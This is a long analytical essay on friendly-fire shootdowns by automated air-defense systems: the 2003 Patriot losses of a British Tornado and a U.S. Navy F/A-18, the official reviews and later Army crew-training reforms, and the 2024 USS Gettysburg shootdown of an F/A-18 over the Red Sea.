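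It is unclear whether Patriot made an error when its radar locked onto the F-16. Government Executive reported that the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover, and that the radar had identified the jet as an enemy. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* described the lock as preparation for firing. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a less reliable source, also says the crew was sheltering, which it attributes to Iraqi mortar fire, but it says the software recognized the F-16 as friendly.

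A radar lock was weak evidence that a launch would follow. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air-power historian Benjamin Lambeth on how often Patriots locked onto aircraft. Several aircrews had to maneuver hard, drop chaff (strips that confuse radar) and radio the airborne controllers to break a Patriot's lock.

The pilot made the clearest misidentification. According to the Defense Science Board's summary, the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". The pilot had little information. A lock warning could mean that an Iraqi missile was about to launch, and after a Patriot had shot down a Tornado, even a Patriot lock was dangerous. Philip Coyle, who had run weapons testing for the Pentagon, thought the pilot did the right thing.

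Some sources count three fratricides and others two, depending on whether they include this incident. The Defense Science Board counted three because in each case one friendly force attacked another. Hawley counted two because he was studying Patriot's own engagements. The count of three is better for judging how well the services could recognize each other, and the count of two is better for judging how often Patriot fired at the wrong target.

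### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to add a safeguard by having batteries put their launchers in standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. The commanders apparently wanted each target checked again before a launch.

Just after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission over Iraq, with a second F/A-18 nearby. White had written in his last e-mail home that avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003).

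The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its battalion's command center, which also labeled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also thought it had detected a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. Each report made operators at the other sites more confident. The command center ordered the second battery to prepare for launch, and two missiles killed White.

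The three reports were weaker evidence than they seemed. Suppose the odds are 400 to 1 against a real missile before anyone reports, and a report is ten times as likely when there is a missile as when there isn't. Three independent reports would change the odds to 2.5 to 1 in favor. If all three come from a single cause, such as interference between radars, they count as one report and the odds are still 40 to 1 against. The operators had no quick way to tell whether the reports were independent.

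Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that the crews had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and doubts that it was the aircraft. In his account, the crew fired at a missile that did not exist, and the interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the expected point and homed on the F/A-18. Theodore Postol suggested to MIT Technology Review that nearby batteries had picked up one another's radar signals, producing false targets that the computer matched to real aircraft. He also thought the interceptors had made surprisingly large course changes to reach the two jets.

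If the track was White's F/A-18, its speed could have exposed the mistake and saved him. If the track was false, its data might have looked like a missile's, and even a perfect IFF reply from his aircraft would have belonged to a different object. IFF may not have helped in either case. According to a May 2003 news report reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan Dennis White* (2004), Patriot did not check for an IFF signal once it had identified something as a missile, because missiles don't carry transponders.

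After this second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, without its specific approval. According to Riggs's sources, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once the next day, but its officers did not fire because they no longer trusted the system. The tracks were apparently friendly aircraft, but a real missile among them would probably have got through.

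### "Bring your launchers to ready"

White's death depended on an order from the battalion's tactical director, who told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready while they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. In that mode, returning a launcher to ready lets the computer fire at any track that meets its criteria, without anyone approving the particular shot. Under this safeguard, an order meant to prepare the launchers therefore had the effect of an order to fire.

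Hawley believes that the director only wanted to get ready, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. However, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a December 2004 news story reposted by NBC News Clone, quotes Central Command's summary that the command center "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that the center meant to fire. According to the summary, "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", but it does not specify which ones.

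If the director meant to fire, semi-automatic mode would probably have delayed the launch by only a few seconds. If he didn't, the accident would not have happened without automatic mode. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so the evidence for whether the director meant to fire is largely what people remembered.

The Army's board of inquiry judged that the director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the missiles launched, and recommended that a general reprimand him. Hawley called this judgment hindsight bias, the tendency to find evidence clearer once the outcome is known. His charge is persuasive on this narrow point. White's father, citing Navy officials, said the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. In that time the director would have had to doubt a track that two batteries had confirmed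 and get the right command to the right battery.

Part of the evidence for the board's view is that an operator could have pressed a key before the launch to see whether the track was moving like a missile or an aircraft, though Riggs's sources said the missiles left before anyone in the battery could check. About 100 miles to the south, another battery had orders to fire at the second F/A-18, which had also appeared as a ballistic missile. Its officers waited to examine the flight data and held fire. Their decision shows that a crew with similar equipment could catch this kind of mistake before a launch, but it doesn't prove that the director could have done the same, because they were farther back and had more time.

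The director's battalion had also been seeing false missiles for weeks. Criticism of the order is therefore reasonable, but criticism of the failure to cancel the engagement afterward is weak. Even criticism of the order has to take account of the commanders who had combined automatic mode with standby launchers.

It is unclear whether anyone was punished. Central Command's spokeswoman said in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted". Hawley describes only a recommendation, so both accounts may be accurate.

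### What the reviews blamed

The official reviews overlapped. Central Command investigated all three incidents, the RAF held its inquiry alongside the Army's, and the Army Research Laboratory used the Army board's documents. The latest analysis, McCarthy's MIT master's thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), covers only the Tornado incident.

| Review | Main explanation | Main remedy |
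|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | Broad classification criteria, permissive rules, rushed firing, an isolated battery and failed IFF | Better IFF warnings and closer planning of airspace |
| Defense Science Board | Poor IFF, no shared air picture, and an operating philosophy unsuited to a sky full of friendly aircraft | Fix Mode 4, share information and give operators more control |
| Army board of inquiry | Limited training and too much faith in technology | Reconsider how much expertise crews need |
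| Army Research Laboratory | Automation that left people with a poorly planned job | Redesign the operators' role and develop expert crews |
| McCarthy | Weak controls at every level from the battery to the theater headquarters | Check IFF in flight, narrow the criteria and limit isolated operation |

The reviews differ most over the role of IFF. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British government agreed that the crew was not negligent, but Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. He named the battery's misidentification as the immediate cause and the failed IFF as one of several contributory factors (Caplin, 2004).

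The British view is stronger. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, but transponders fail regularly, and a system that treats the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile will engage some of the aircraft whose transponders have failed. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that many exercises had revealed problems with Mode 4 and no one had fixed them.

The board's second criticism was that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the airborne radar planes did not reliably share and match their tracks, which could leave a battery "very much alone". This fits the Tornado loss well but the F/A-18 loss less well, because in the second case two batteries and a command center did share information and became more certain of a mistake. More communication helps only if someone in the network has independent evidence.

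The board's third criticism was that crews ran Patriot in a largely automatic mode suited to heavy missile attacks, when they faced nine missiles and an enormous number of friendly flights. It wanted operators to have more control. Its public summary also called the missile defense "a substantial success" and did not estimate how many missiles might get through if crews took longer to decide.

The Army board's report is classified, and the public knows it mainly from Hawley's quotations. He reports that the board criticized training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. His article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) adds the board's complaint about a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". These criticisms are hard to reconcile with a reprimand for one director, who had presumably received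 the same training.

### The Army Research Laboratory's causal model

General Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's team to explain how Patriot units had got into a position where losses like the two shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than to reconstruct the shootdowns again. In October 2004, the team presented a chain of causes that began decades earlier.

1. "Undisciplined automation" left operators with whatever the computer could not handle.
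2. Developers looked for technical fixes to the misclassifications seen in tests but did not fully solve the problem, and crews did not learn of it.
3. After 1991, Patriot units encouraged unquestioning trust in the system. Crews practiced routines until they were good at them and took this for readiness to fight, and the Army's system of postings put inexperienced people in key seats.
4. In combat, crews relied on the computer's classifications more than they should have, and friendly aircraft were in the way.

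The model is valuable because it explains why sensible people made these mistakes. It also highlights decisions that someone could have changed in peacetime. In particular, developers assumed that operators would catch the computer's classification errors, but no one had tested whether they could.

This explanation can show why errors were likely, but not why they happened in these two engagements, because the same equipment, training and culture also produced nine engagements of real missiles and a battery that held its fire against the second F/A-18. To test it, researchers would have to compare crews with different training or different degrees of trust, but the team studied only the two that failed. Hawley had also held this explanation since 1992, which doesn't make it wrong but means he didn't begin the review without a prior view.

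The Tornado loss fits the last step of the model quite well, since the crew accepted a classification they might have questioned. The F/A-18 loss is harder to place. If the director did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode, his not knowing what the automation was about to do was more of a problem than his trust in it.

### The MIT analysis of the Tornado

McCarthy used a method developed by his supervisor, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard. The analyst examines, at each level of an organization, what people were supposed to prevent, what they believed and why their actions seemed reasonable. In this case, the beliefs at each level made the others more dangerous. The Patriot crew believed that they were defending themselves against a missile, the Tornado crew believed that their IFF worked, and the battalion may have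 let the battery operate without a data link because it expected IFF to identify friendly aircraft.

The method raised a question that the British summary had not addressed. If the Tornado never answered an IFF query, why did no one notice during a whole combat mission? An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault, and controllers normally query aircraft as they enter controlled airspace. McCarthy recommended a check at each handover between controllers. He also wanted an independent source to check the codes in an aircraft, because if ground crew load the wrong codes, comparing them with their own list will not reveal the error.

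He had no new evidence about the accident and worked mainly from the British and Defense Science Board summaries. Some of his explanations are therefore inferences, such as his view that the battery's radio link was too slow for anyone at the battalion to identify the Tornado in time. His recommendations are more specific than the laboratory's, but they would have done less to protect White, because the batteries in his case had a working link to their battalion.

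### Two in 11 or two in 41,000

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of engagements were fratricides. Hawley called this rate unacceptable. The Defense Science Board compared the same two losses with 41,000 coalition flights, a rate of about 0.005%. It also judged that Patriot had certainly destroyed eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth.

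| Question | Result in 2003 |
|---|---|
| When Patriot engaged something, how often was it a friendly aircraft? | 2 of 11, or 18% |
| How often did a friendly flight end with a Patriot shooting it down? | 2 of 41,000, or 0.005% |
| How many of the missiles that threatened defended areas did Patriot destroy? | 8 or 9 of 9 |

All three figures are correct. The first matters most to an officer who is about to authorize a shot, but it depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at defended areas instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and still shot down two friendly aircraft, the rate would have been 2% with the same equipment and crews. The number of engagements was also low partly because crews chose not to engage some missiles. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews did not fire at another six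 because of where the computer predicted those missiles would land.

The second figure matters more to pilots, but it understates the risk to those who flew near Patriot. Many of the 41,000 flights may never have come within range of a battery, while others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to appear. Pilots also considered Patriot's share of the coalition planes lost to fire of any kind, which was two of four by the count in the May 2003 news report.

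Both rates are imprecise because they are based on only two events. A standard 95% confidence interval for two fratricides in 11 engagements runs from about 2% to 52%. For the loss rate per flight, it runs from about one in 170,000 flights to one in 6,000.

Both rates also leave out the mistakes that did not kill anyone. The displays showed hundreds of false missile tracks, according to Riggs, and crews held fire on nearly all of them. The shootdowns are a poor measure of how often the computer was wrong, because they include only the errors that were not stopped by the crew, the rules or luck.

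## What the Army changed in Patriot crews and training after 2004

In 2004, Hawley's office at the Army Research Laboratory received an email from General Vane asking, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" According to Hawley, Vane described a Patriot crew's day as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

The vigilance research that began with Mackworth could answer only part of this, because an alert operator can still believe the system when it mislabels a track. Vane, whose question gave the Patriot Vigilance project its name, received two recommendations that October, neither of them about alertness as such. The first was to re-examine the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that soldiers, rather than the computer, made the firing decisions. The second was to develop more expert crews. Hawley notes that the Defense Science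 Board made similar recommendations a month later and wanted crews to practice on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

The Army official who represented Patriot's users then asked the laboratory for two more detailed reports to show air defenders "what right looks like". The reports, one on design and one on training, came out in 2006.

### Expertise in place of drills

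Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares wrote the design report. As Drzymala and colleagues summarize its standard, a firing decision should come from conscious problem solving. By that standard, a crew that approves every recommendation is not in control, even in semi-automatic mode.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) argued in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that crews needed "deliberate practice", which means long, repeated work on a skill under a coach who explains why each decision was good or bad. Much of the training they had seen in Patriot units was closer to free play, because crews ran through a scenario without close supervision or useful feedback.

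Suppose a scenario includes a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder descending toward the battery. In a drill, the crew passes if it completes each step correctly and on time. In deliberate practice, a coach would ask what evidence supported the computer's label and what else could explain that evidence, then run a different version of the problem. The variation matters because, in the researchers' experience, a group starts to recognize a scenario and tailor its responses to it after about three uses. They therefore warned against simply adding the 2003 accidents to the course, because crews would learn them as another routine.

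It remained unclear whether beginners should first learn on less automated equipment, since a computer that does most of the work gives them little chance to build skill in stages. It was also unclear whether even well-prepared operators could learn to trust the computer in some situations and doubt it in others.

The report also compared Patriot training times with an estimate that a beginner in any complex activity needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. An American officer could qualify to run a Patriot battery's console after about eight months, and an enlisted assistant after about nine. More than half of the assistant's 19-week course covered maintenance, which left less than ten weeks for learning to fight air battles. Training in the unit could then take as little as four months.

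An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months to qualify for the same job, about half in courses and half in a unit. Israeli operators lost their place on alert crews if they failed a periodic exam. American air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports needed 28 to 40 months.

The U.S. Army therefore trained its operators much faster than two organizations that did similar work. This comparison doesn't show how many friendly aircraft a longer course would save, because Hawley and colleagues gave no error rates for the Israeli crews and did not claim that either organization had found the right course length. The 5,000-hour figure also comes from general research on skill rather than research on Patriot crews.

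### The 2006 software test

Engineers wrote a software package, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. The Army tested it with soldiers in 2006 and used the same test to try out a battalion-level fire coordination center, which resembled the combat information center of an Aegis ship. If the center worked, it would take over the decision to fire from the crews in the vans.

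According to Hawley, the center's extra people and information had to make engagement decisions more accurate, and the center still had to reach those decisions in time. These goals could conflict because a larger team can gather more evidence but needs longer to discuss it.

The test could not settle either question because the crews were not ready. Hawley's team had watched the unit prepare since the fall of 2005. The soldiers completed their scheduled training events but did not reach the level of performance the events were supposed to produce. During the test, the planners rewrote events to work around what the crews could not do. Fratricides still happened too often, as did the dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections that can lead to them, but Hawley did not publish a count.

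When a badly trained crew shoots down a simulated friendly aircraft, the result alone can't show whether the cause was the software, the new center or the training. Hawley's team was also not a neutral observer, because it had just written about the faults of the training it was judging. But the Army Evaluation Center reached a similar conclusion, that operators needed more training for the new software than the Army's standard provided.

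Hawley describes "enormous pressure" to support the software's release on the promise that someone would fix the problems later. The formal request for release mostly ignored the human problems. Army rules made this easier. When a test revealed faulty equipment, the program manager had to produce a plan to correct it, which evaluators monitored, but they had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training.

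### Weapon Safe and the training trial

The clearest change to the equipment was a feature called Weapon Safe. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that it had the same effect as keeping launchers in standby, without the drawbacks. It required operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. With this feature, the order to bring launchers to ready in April 2003 would not by itself have let the computer fire at the false track that led to Lieutenant White's death. The feature would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, because that crew chose to fire.

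Changing the training was harder. After seeing how badly the 2006 preparation had gone, Hawley and Mares wrote *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (2007), a practical guide for battalion commanders. They used one battalion's certification program as an example and suggested improvements. Crews in that program worked through 12 stages, four each for basic, intermediate and advanced skills.

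The laboratory and the Army's air-defense school then tried their methods in another battalion. Hawley (2007) documented the trial in *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery*. Crews normally practiced in the training mode built into Patriot's own consoles. Staff at an advanced simulation facility often found that crews who had trained this way needed remedial lessons before they could use the facility properly. In the trial, crews received separate simulators, new lessons and expert soldiers as instructors, and they used deliberate practice throughout.

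In his 2011 article, Hawley called the results positive, both for how well the training worked and for how the soldiers received it. He gave no scores and mentioned no comparison group, and the people who designed the training also ran the trial. The trial is therefore good evidence that a working battalion can train this way, but it does little to show that crews would identify aircraft more accurately afterwards.

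The trial made air defenders more willing to buy separate simulators, and units became able to acquire them. The Army did little to follow up on deliberate practice, which Hawley's team considered the most important part of the reform.

### The Pentagon's test office

J. Michael Gilmore directed the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests of weapons independently of the services. After the next Patriot software test, he concluded that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The Army Evaluation Center had reached almost exactly the same conclusion about the 2006 software.

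A third test ran from May 2012 to January 2013. In its report for 2013, the test office wrote that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements", as it had been in both earlier tests. The Army had moved many of the unit's experienced operators to deploying units before the third test, which partly explains its result but not the same finding in the two earlier tests.

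The test office's 2016 report repeats the finding but relies on the same 2012–2013 test, so it isn't new evidence about training in 2016. But the office still listed better training among the recommendations the Army had not yet satisfied. Several other unmet recommendations relate directly to the losses of 2003.

- The office wanted Patriot tests during joint exercises with many types of aircraft, the conditions in which crews are most likely to confuse friends and enemies.
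- It wanted a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, the class of weapon for which the computer had mistaken the Tornado. The Army postponed this to 2021 because it had no suitable target.
- It wanted target launches at unannounced times within long windows.

The recommendation about unannounced launches comes closest to Vane's original question. A crew that knows a target will appear in the next few minutes is not keeping a long watch, so a successful interception is almost no evidence of its vigilance.

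In 2015 the Army ground-tested another software version, mostly with simulated targets. It hoped the new version would reduce false tracks and improve identification, but Patriot did not always detect and classify targets properly. The software also sent too many identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, and its IFF performance seemed worse than the previous version's. The Army changed the software and planned to check the correction in the next operational test. The version's training software sometimes produced spurious alerts and displayed targets incorrectly, which could mislead trainees about how the real system fails.

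### What the soldiers thought

Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, found that training for most air defenders still emphasized technical knowledge over decision making. They developed a desktop program that gave new operators the kinds of problems experts face. It used a fictional mission in the southeastern United States and unclassified information, so soldiers could practice without a simulator that reproduced Patriot's classified capabilities.

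Soldiers at Fort Bragg rated their own understanding and skills before and after using it. Their ratings rose by a statistically significant amount in six of 11 areas. This suggests that useful practice doesn't always need expensive equipment, but self-ratings are weak evidence that soldiers would make better decisions in combat.

In a 2019 study by Drzymala and colleagues, 29 soldiers, trainers and evaluators ranked eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the most harmful. More encouragingly, automation bias received an average rank of only 3.0. Most of the soldiers said their training had stressed its consequences so strongly that they would not simply accept the computer's recommendation to fire.

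This shows that the Army had changed what it told its crews, an improvement on teaching them to trust the system without question. The crews may still have been prone to automation bias, because people who accept a wrong label usually don't know they are doing so. The warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists, worried about this bias more than the others did, but the groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

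The soldiers' greatest concern, averaging 6.9, was an incomplete understanding of how the system works. They said an operator might know which setting to change after receiving an order but not how the change would affect the system's performance. Such an operator could be suspicious of the computer in general and still not know when to question it.

### Deployments and experience

Long deployments have both helped and hurt crew experience. Soldiers told Drzymala's team that they learned much of what they knew about the system while deployed, when they had time and access to the equipment. They also keep watches that typically last 12 to 24 hours on deployment, which they rarely do at home. But deployments take experienced people away from the units where they would teach others, as happened before the 2012 test.

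In 2011 Hawley attributed some of the turnover to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and a considerable amount to the Army's ordinary system of postings, which moved people on before they became proficient. The 15 operators in the 2019 study had an average of 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, compared with 13 years for the trainers. The operators' average is more than the two years in the 5,000-hour estimate, but it counts all their time with Patriot, and only part of that would have been spent practicing air battles.

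In June 2025 Patriot crews defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that about 44 American soldiers took part. The oldest was a 28-year-old captain, and the youngest was 21 and had been in the Army for less than two years. Their success shows that a young crew can handle a missile attack. It is weaker evidence that such a crew can tell friendly aircraft from enemy targets, because Qatar had closed its airspace and the crews were expecting missiles.

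### The Integrated Battle Command System

The Army's largest change to the crew's job is the Integrated Battle Command System, which replaces Patriot's control vans with standard operations centers. It connects several kinds of radar and launcher to one network. Operators see a combined air picture and can engage a target with a launcher that is not attached to the radar tracking it.

In a November 2015 flight test, Patriot destroyed a low-flying cruise missile using data from a separate Sentinel radar, according to the test office. In another test the following April, it hit a ballistic missile, and hit a cruise missile with its second shot after the first missed.

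A combined picture could have helped the isolated battery that shot down the Tornado, because a radar in another location might have shown an aircraft. A second radar can also expose a false track if it isn't affected by the same interference. But the computer merges the radars' data before the crew sees it. Unless the display also shows when the radars' data conflict, the crew may see a single symbol that looks certain and miss a conflict that two separate displays would have revealed.

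Operators of the new system also have to understand how several radars and missiles behave and how the network combines them. Patriot soldiers already considered poor understanding of a single system their most serious problem. Drzymala and colleagues watched three days of the new system's operational testing and expected the same supervisory skills to matter there.

The early flight tests measured whether the network could deliver data and whether missiles hit their targets, so they provided little evidence of how well operators supervise the network. The software was unstable during the Army's first user test in 2016, and the Army held another in 2020 before full-rate production began in 2023. Better interception results would not answer the question from 2006 of whether a larger team with more information identifies aircraft more accurately and still decides in time.

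### Is reliable supervision too much to ask?

The table shows the status of the main recommendations as of 2017, based on Hawley's 2011 article and his 2017 account. Hawley had campaigned for most of these changes, so Army officials might judge progress on some of them more generously.

| Recommendation | What the Army did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Require a person's consent before firing | Added Weapon Safe | Adopted |
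| Accept that the computer can be wrong | Taught trainees to query the system and check its classifications | Adopted |
| Redesign operators' roles and the chain of command | Tested a coordination center and added oversight of firing decisions | Partly adopted |
| Train on confusing and surprising cases | Added incidents like those of 2003 to older courses | Partly adopted |
| Rebuild training around deliberate practice | Held a trial and made separate simulators available | Mostly dropped |
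| Lengthen training | Made no substantial increase | Not adopted |
| Keep crews in their jobs until they are proficient | Kept its usual system of postings | Not adopted |

The Army mostly adopted changes it could make with new equipment or an extra lesson, but not those that required more of its soldiers' time. Hawley reported in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

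By then he was more pessimistic than in 2006. He wrote that reliable supervision of a complex automated system was in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation", and that he was no longer sure what adequate training for the job would be. He still supported highly automated air defense, especially against large missile attacks, but thought crews should learn from experience when to trust it.

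The crews that made mistakes in 2003 and in the later tests had short training, and many had little experience. The Army never gave a large number of stable crews the training he recommended, so his evidence can't show that well-prepared crews would also fail. But the Army has no published test showing that its changes reduced mistaken engagements, so its main evidence of improvement is that it made the changes.

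The demand is also more reasonable if the computer makes fewer mistakes. If it labels 400 friendly aircraft hostile during a war, crews that catch 99% of the errors will still fire at four of those aircraft. If better software reduces the errors to 40, crews that catch only 90% will also fire at four. Training is unlikely to make crews 99% reliable at spotting subtle errors under pressure, but experienced operators who have time to check might reach 90%.

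Hawley's pessimism about long watches is easier to defend. Research since Mackworth gives little reason to expect anyone, however well trained, to stay fully alert through a 12- or 24-hour shift. Shorter shifts would help, but they would require more qualified crews, and the force already struggles to keep experienced operators in place.

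## USS Gettysburg and the Red Sea, 2024–2025

Early on December 22, 2024, twenty-one years after the Patriot friendly-fire losses in Iraq, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg launched missiles at two Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed one jet moments after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The second narrowly missed the other jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

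The Navy released its investigation on December 4, 2025, with heavy redactions. According to Air Force Times, it runs to 152 pages, and the admiral who oversaw it commanded a different carrier strike group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group and too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up, and insisting, when a colleague seems to be making a mistake.

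### Seven days out of 45

The Gettysburg ran air defense for the Truman's carrier strike group (the carrier, its aircraft and the warships that protect it) but had spent little time with the group. The Navy had planned a ten-day exercise for the whole group before the deployment but cut it to two days because of a shortage of refueling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It reached the Red Sea on December 18, three days before the group's first strike on the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement attacking ships from Yemen.

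A member of the strike group's staff told investigators that the short exercise had left no time to find out what didn't work and try something else. The Gettysburg's crew also took no part in planning the strike. Members of the watch team in the CIC did not understand the strike's timing, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. The carrier's air wing had written an air-defense briefing for the night, but it did not reach every unit.

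### From the strike to the second missile

The times below are in GMT, which is why some accounts date the incident to December 21. The strike began at about 5 p.m. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share tracks, failed at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected, and the carrier strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

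Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to air defense. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. The first jet that his ship would hit was working as a tanker that night. It joined the search for drones, refueled two other jets and then was cleared to land. Its crew had instructions to stay 15 miles from the cruiser and the destroyers, according to The Aviationist's *Let's Examine the Pilots' Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024).

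While the jets were flying back, the CIC changed watch. A helicopter was landing on the Gettysburg, so the crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the missile launches. The group's radar plane was having trouble with its radar. Some radio messages about the returning aircraft went unacknowledged, and people on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. Two jets still in the air appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the CIC team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

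The Gettysburg fired twice between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The crew of the first jet thought the missile was chasing a drone until it turned toward them. The crew of the second saw the explosion and then another launch. They considered ejecting but used their afterburners to speed up, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

The aircrew saw this second missile's motor burn out, felt their jet shake as the missile passed and watched it explode in the water. A missile keeps flying after its motor burns out, so their account is consistent with an ordinary miss. It gives little support to the idea that someone on the ship had stopped the missile, which the Washington Times (2025) could suggest by reporting that it "deactivated before impact".

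### A fault that the new watch didn't know about

The ship's IFF should have shown that the jets were friendly, but it had been failing intermittently for weeks. Sailors told investigators that old replies stayed on the screen, replies in the encrypted military mode did not appear, and replies did not match up with the tracks on the network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. An aircraft can also show that it is friendly by reporting its position and identity over Link 16, but investigators listed a fault in that function as well.

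Many people therefore knew that the IFF was unreliable. But The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that sailors had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command, and that those on watch during the launches did not know the IFF was down. According to Air Force Times, the strike group had also done almost nothing about the earlier faults. Investigators blamed the "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

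An intermittent IFF fault is harder to manage than a complete breakdown. If IFF works most of the time, each missing reply looks like evidence that an aircraft is not friendly, whereas a crew that knows IFF is not working at all also knows that a missing reply is meaningless. Bainbridge had asked for automatic systems that fail obviously, but this one failed intermittently.

A simple calculation shows how much not knowing about the fault could matter. Suppose ten friendly aircraft approach the carrier for every enemy missile, and working IFF gets a reply from 98% of friends and never from a missile. A track that doesn't reply is then a missile about 83% of the time. If the IFF is missing half of the friendly aircraft, the figure falls to about 17%, but the screen looks the same. The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed made the error worse, because it left the crew with almost no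 explanation for an unknown track except an enemy.

The change of watch probably contributed too. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, a sailor who takes over a console during an air battle needs time to learn the situation, including which equipment is not working.

### "Stop shooting at us"

At 11:25 p.m. a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as an enemy missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident began to spread, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain did not cancel the engagement or order anyone to hold or cease fire.

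That delay can't explain the first launch, and it could explain the second only if an order could have reached the Gettysburg within about a minute. For the rest of the five minutes, the silence mattered mainly for the third jet and anyone else still in the air. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators did conclude that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot.

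The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire were "ignored or unheard". If the cruiser's crew did not hear the calls, the remedy is to improve the radio circuits and reduce how many one person has to follow. If people heard the calls and dismissed them, they had probably become too sure of the threat to take in contrary evidence, as happened on the Vincennes. The carrier and the cruiser also gave aircrews conflicting information.

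### The judgment on the captain

News outlets differ on the wording of the investigation's most quoted phrase. The War Zone quotes it as calling the captain's decision to engage "neither responsible nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), Task & Purpose, The Washington Times, The Aviationist and Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* all have "neither reasonable nor prudent". "Reasonable" is almost certainly correct, and it makes the criticism more pointed by suggesting that a sensible captain in the same position would not have fired.

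Investigators found that Hodges had low situation awareness and that his CIC team could not help him regain it. They accepted that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. But they thought he had been able to understand and reduce the two main weaknesses, the faulty equipment and the watch team's poor proficiency.

They also severely criticized everyone else, writing that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" but did not provide forceful backup. According to Breaking Defense, people at every level missed warning signs or kept their concerns to themselves, and relied too heavily on information from the ship's technology.

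The finding about sufficient information is true of the group as a whole, but not necessarily of any one person. People on the carrier could know that jets were still returning, and some of the cruiser's sailors knew that the IFF kept failing, but the officer who most needed both facts seems to have had neither at the right moment. The finding may also partly reflect hindsight, as Hawley argued about the Patriot director in 2003, because "unknown" symbols look more like friendly jets once everyone knows what they were.

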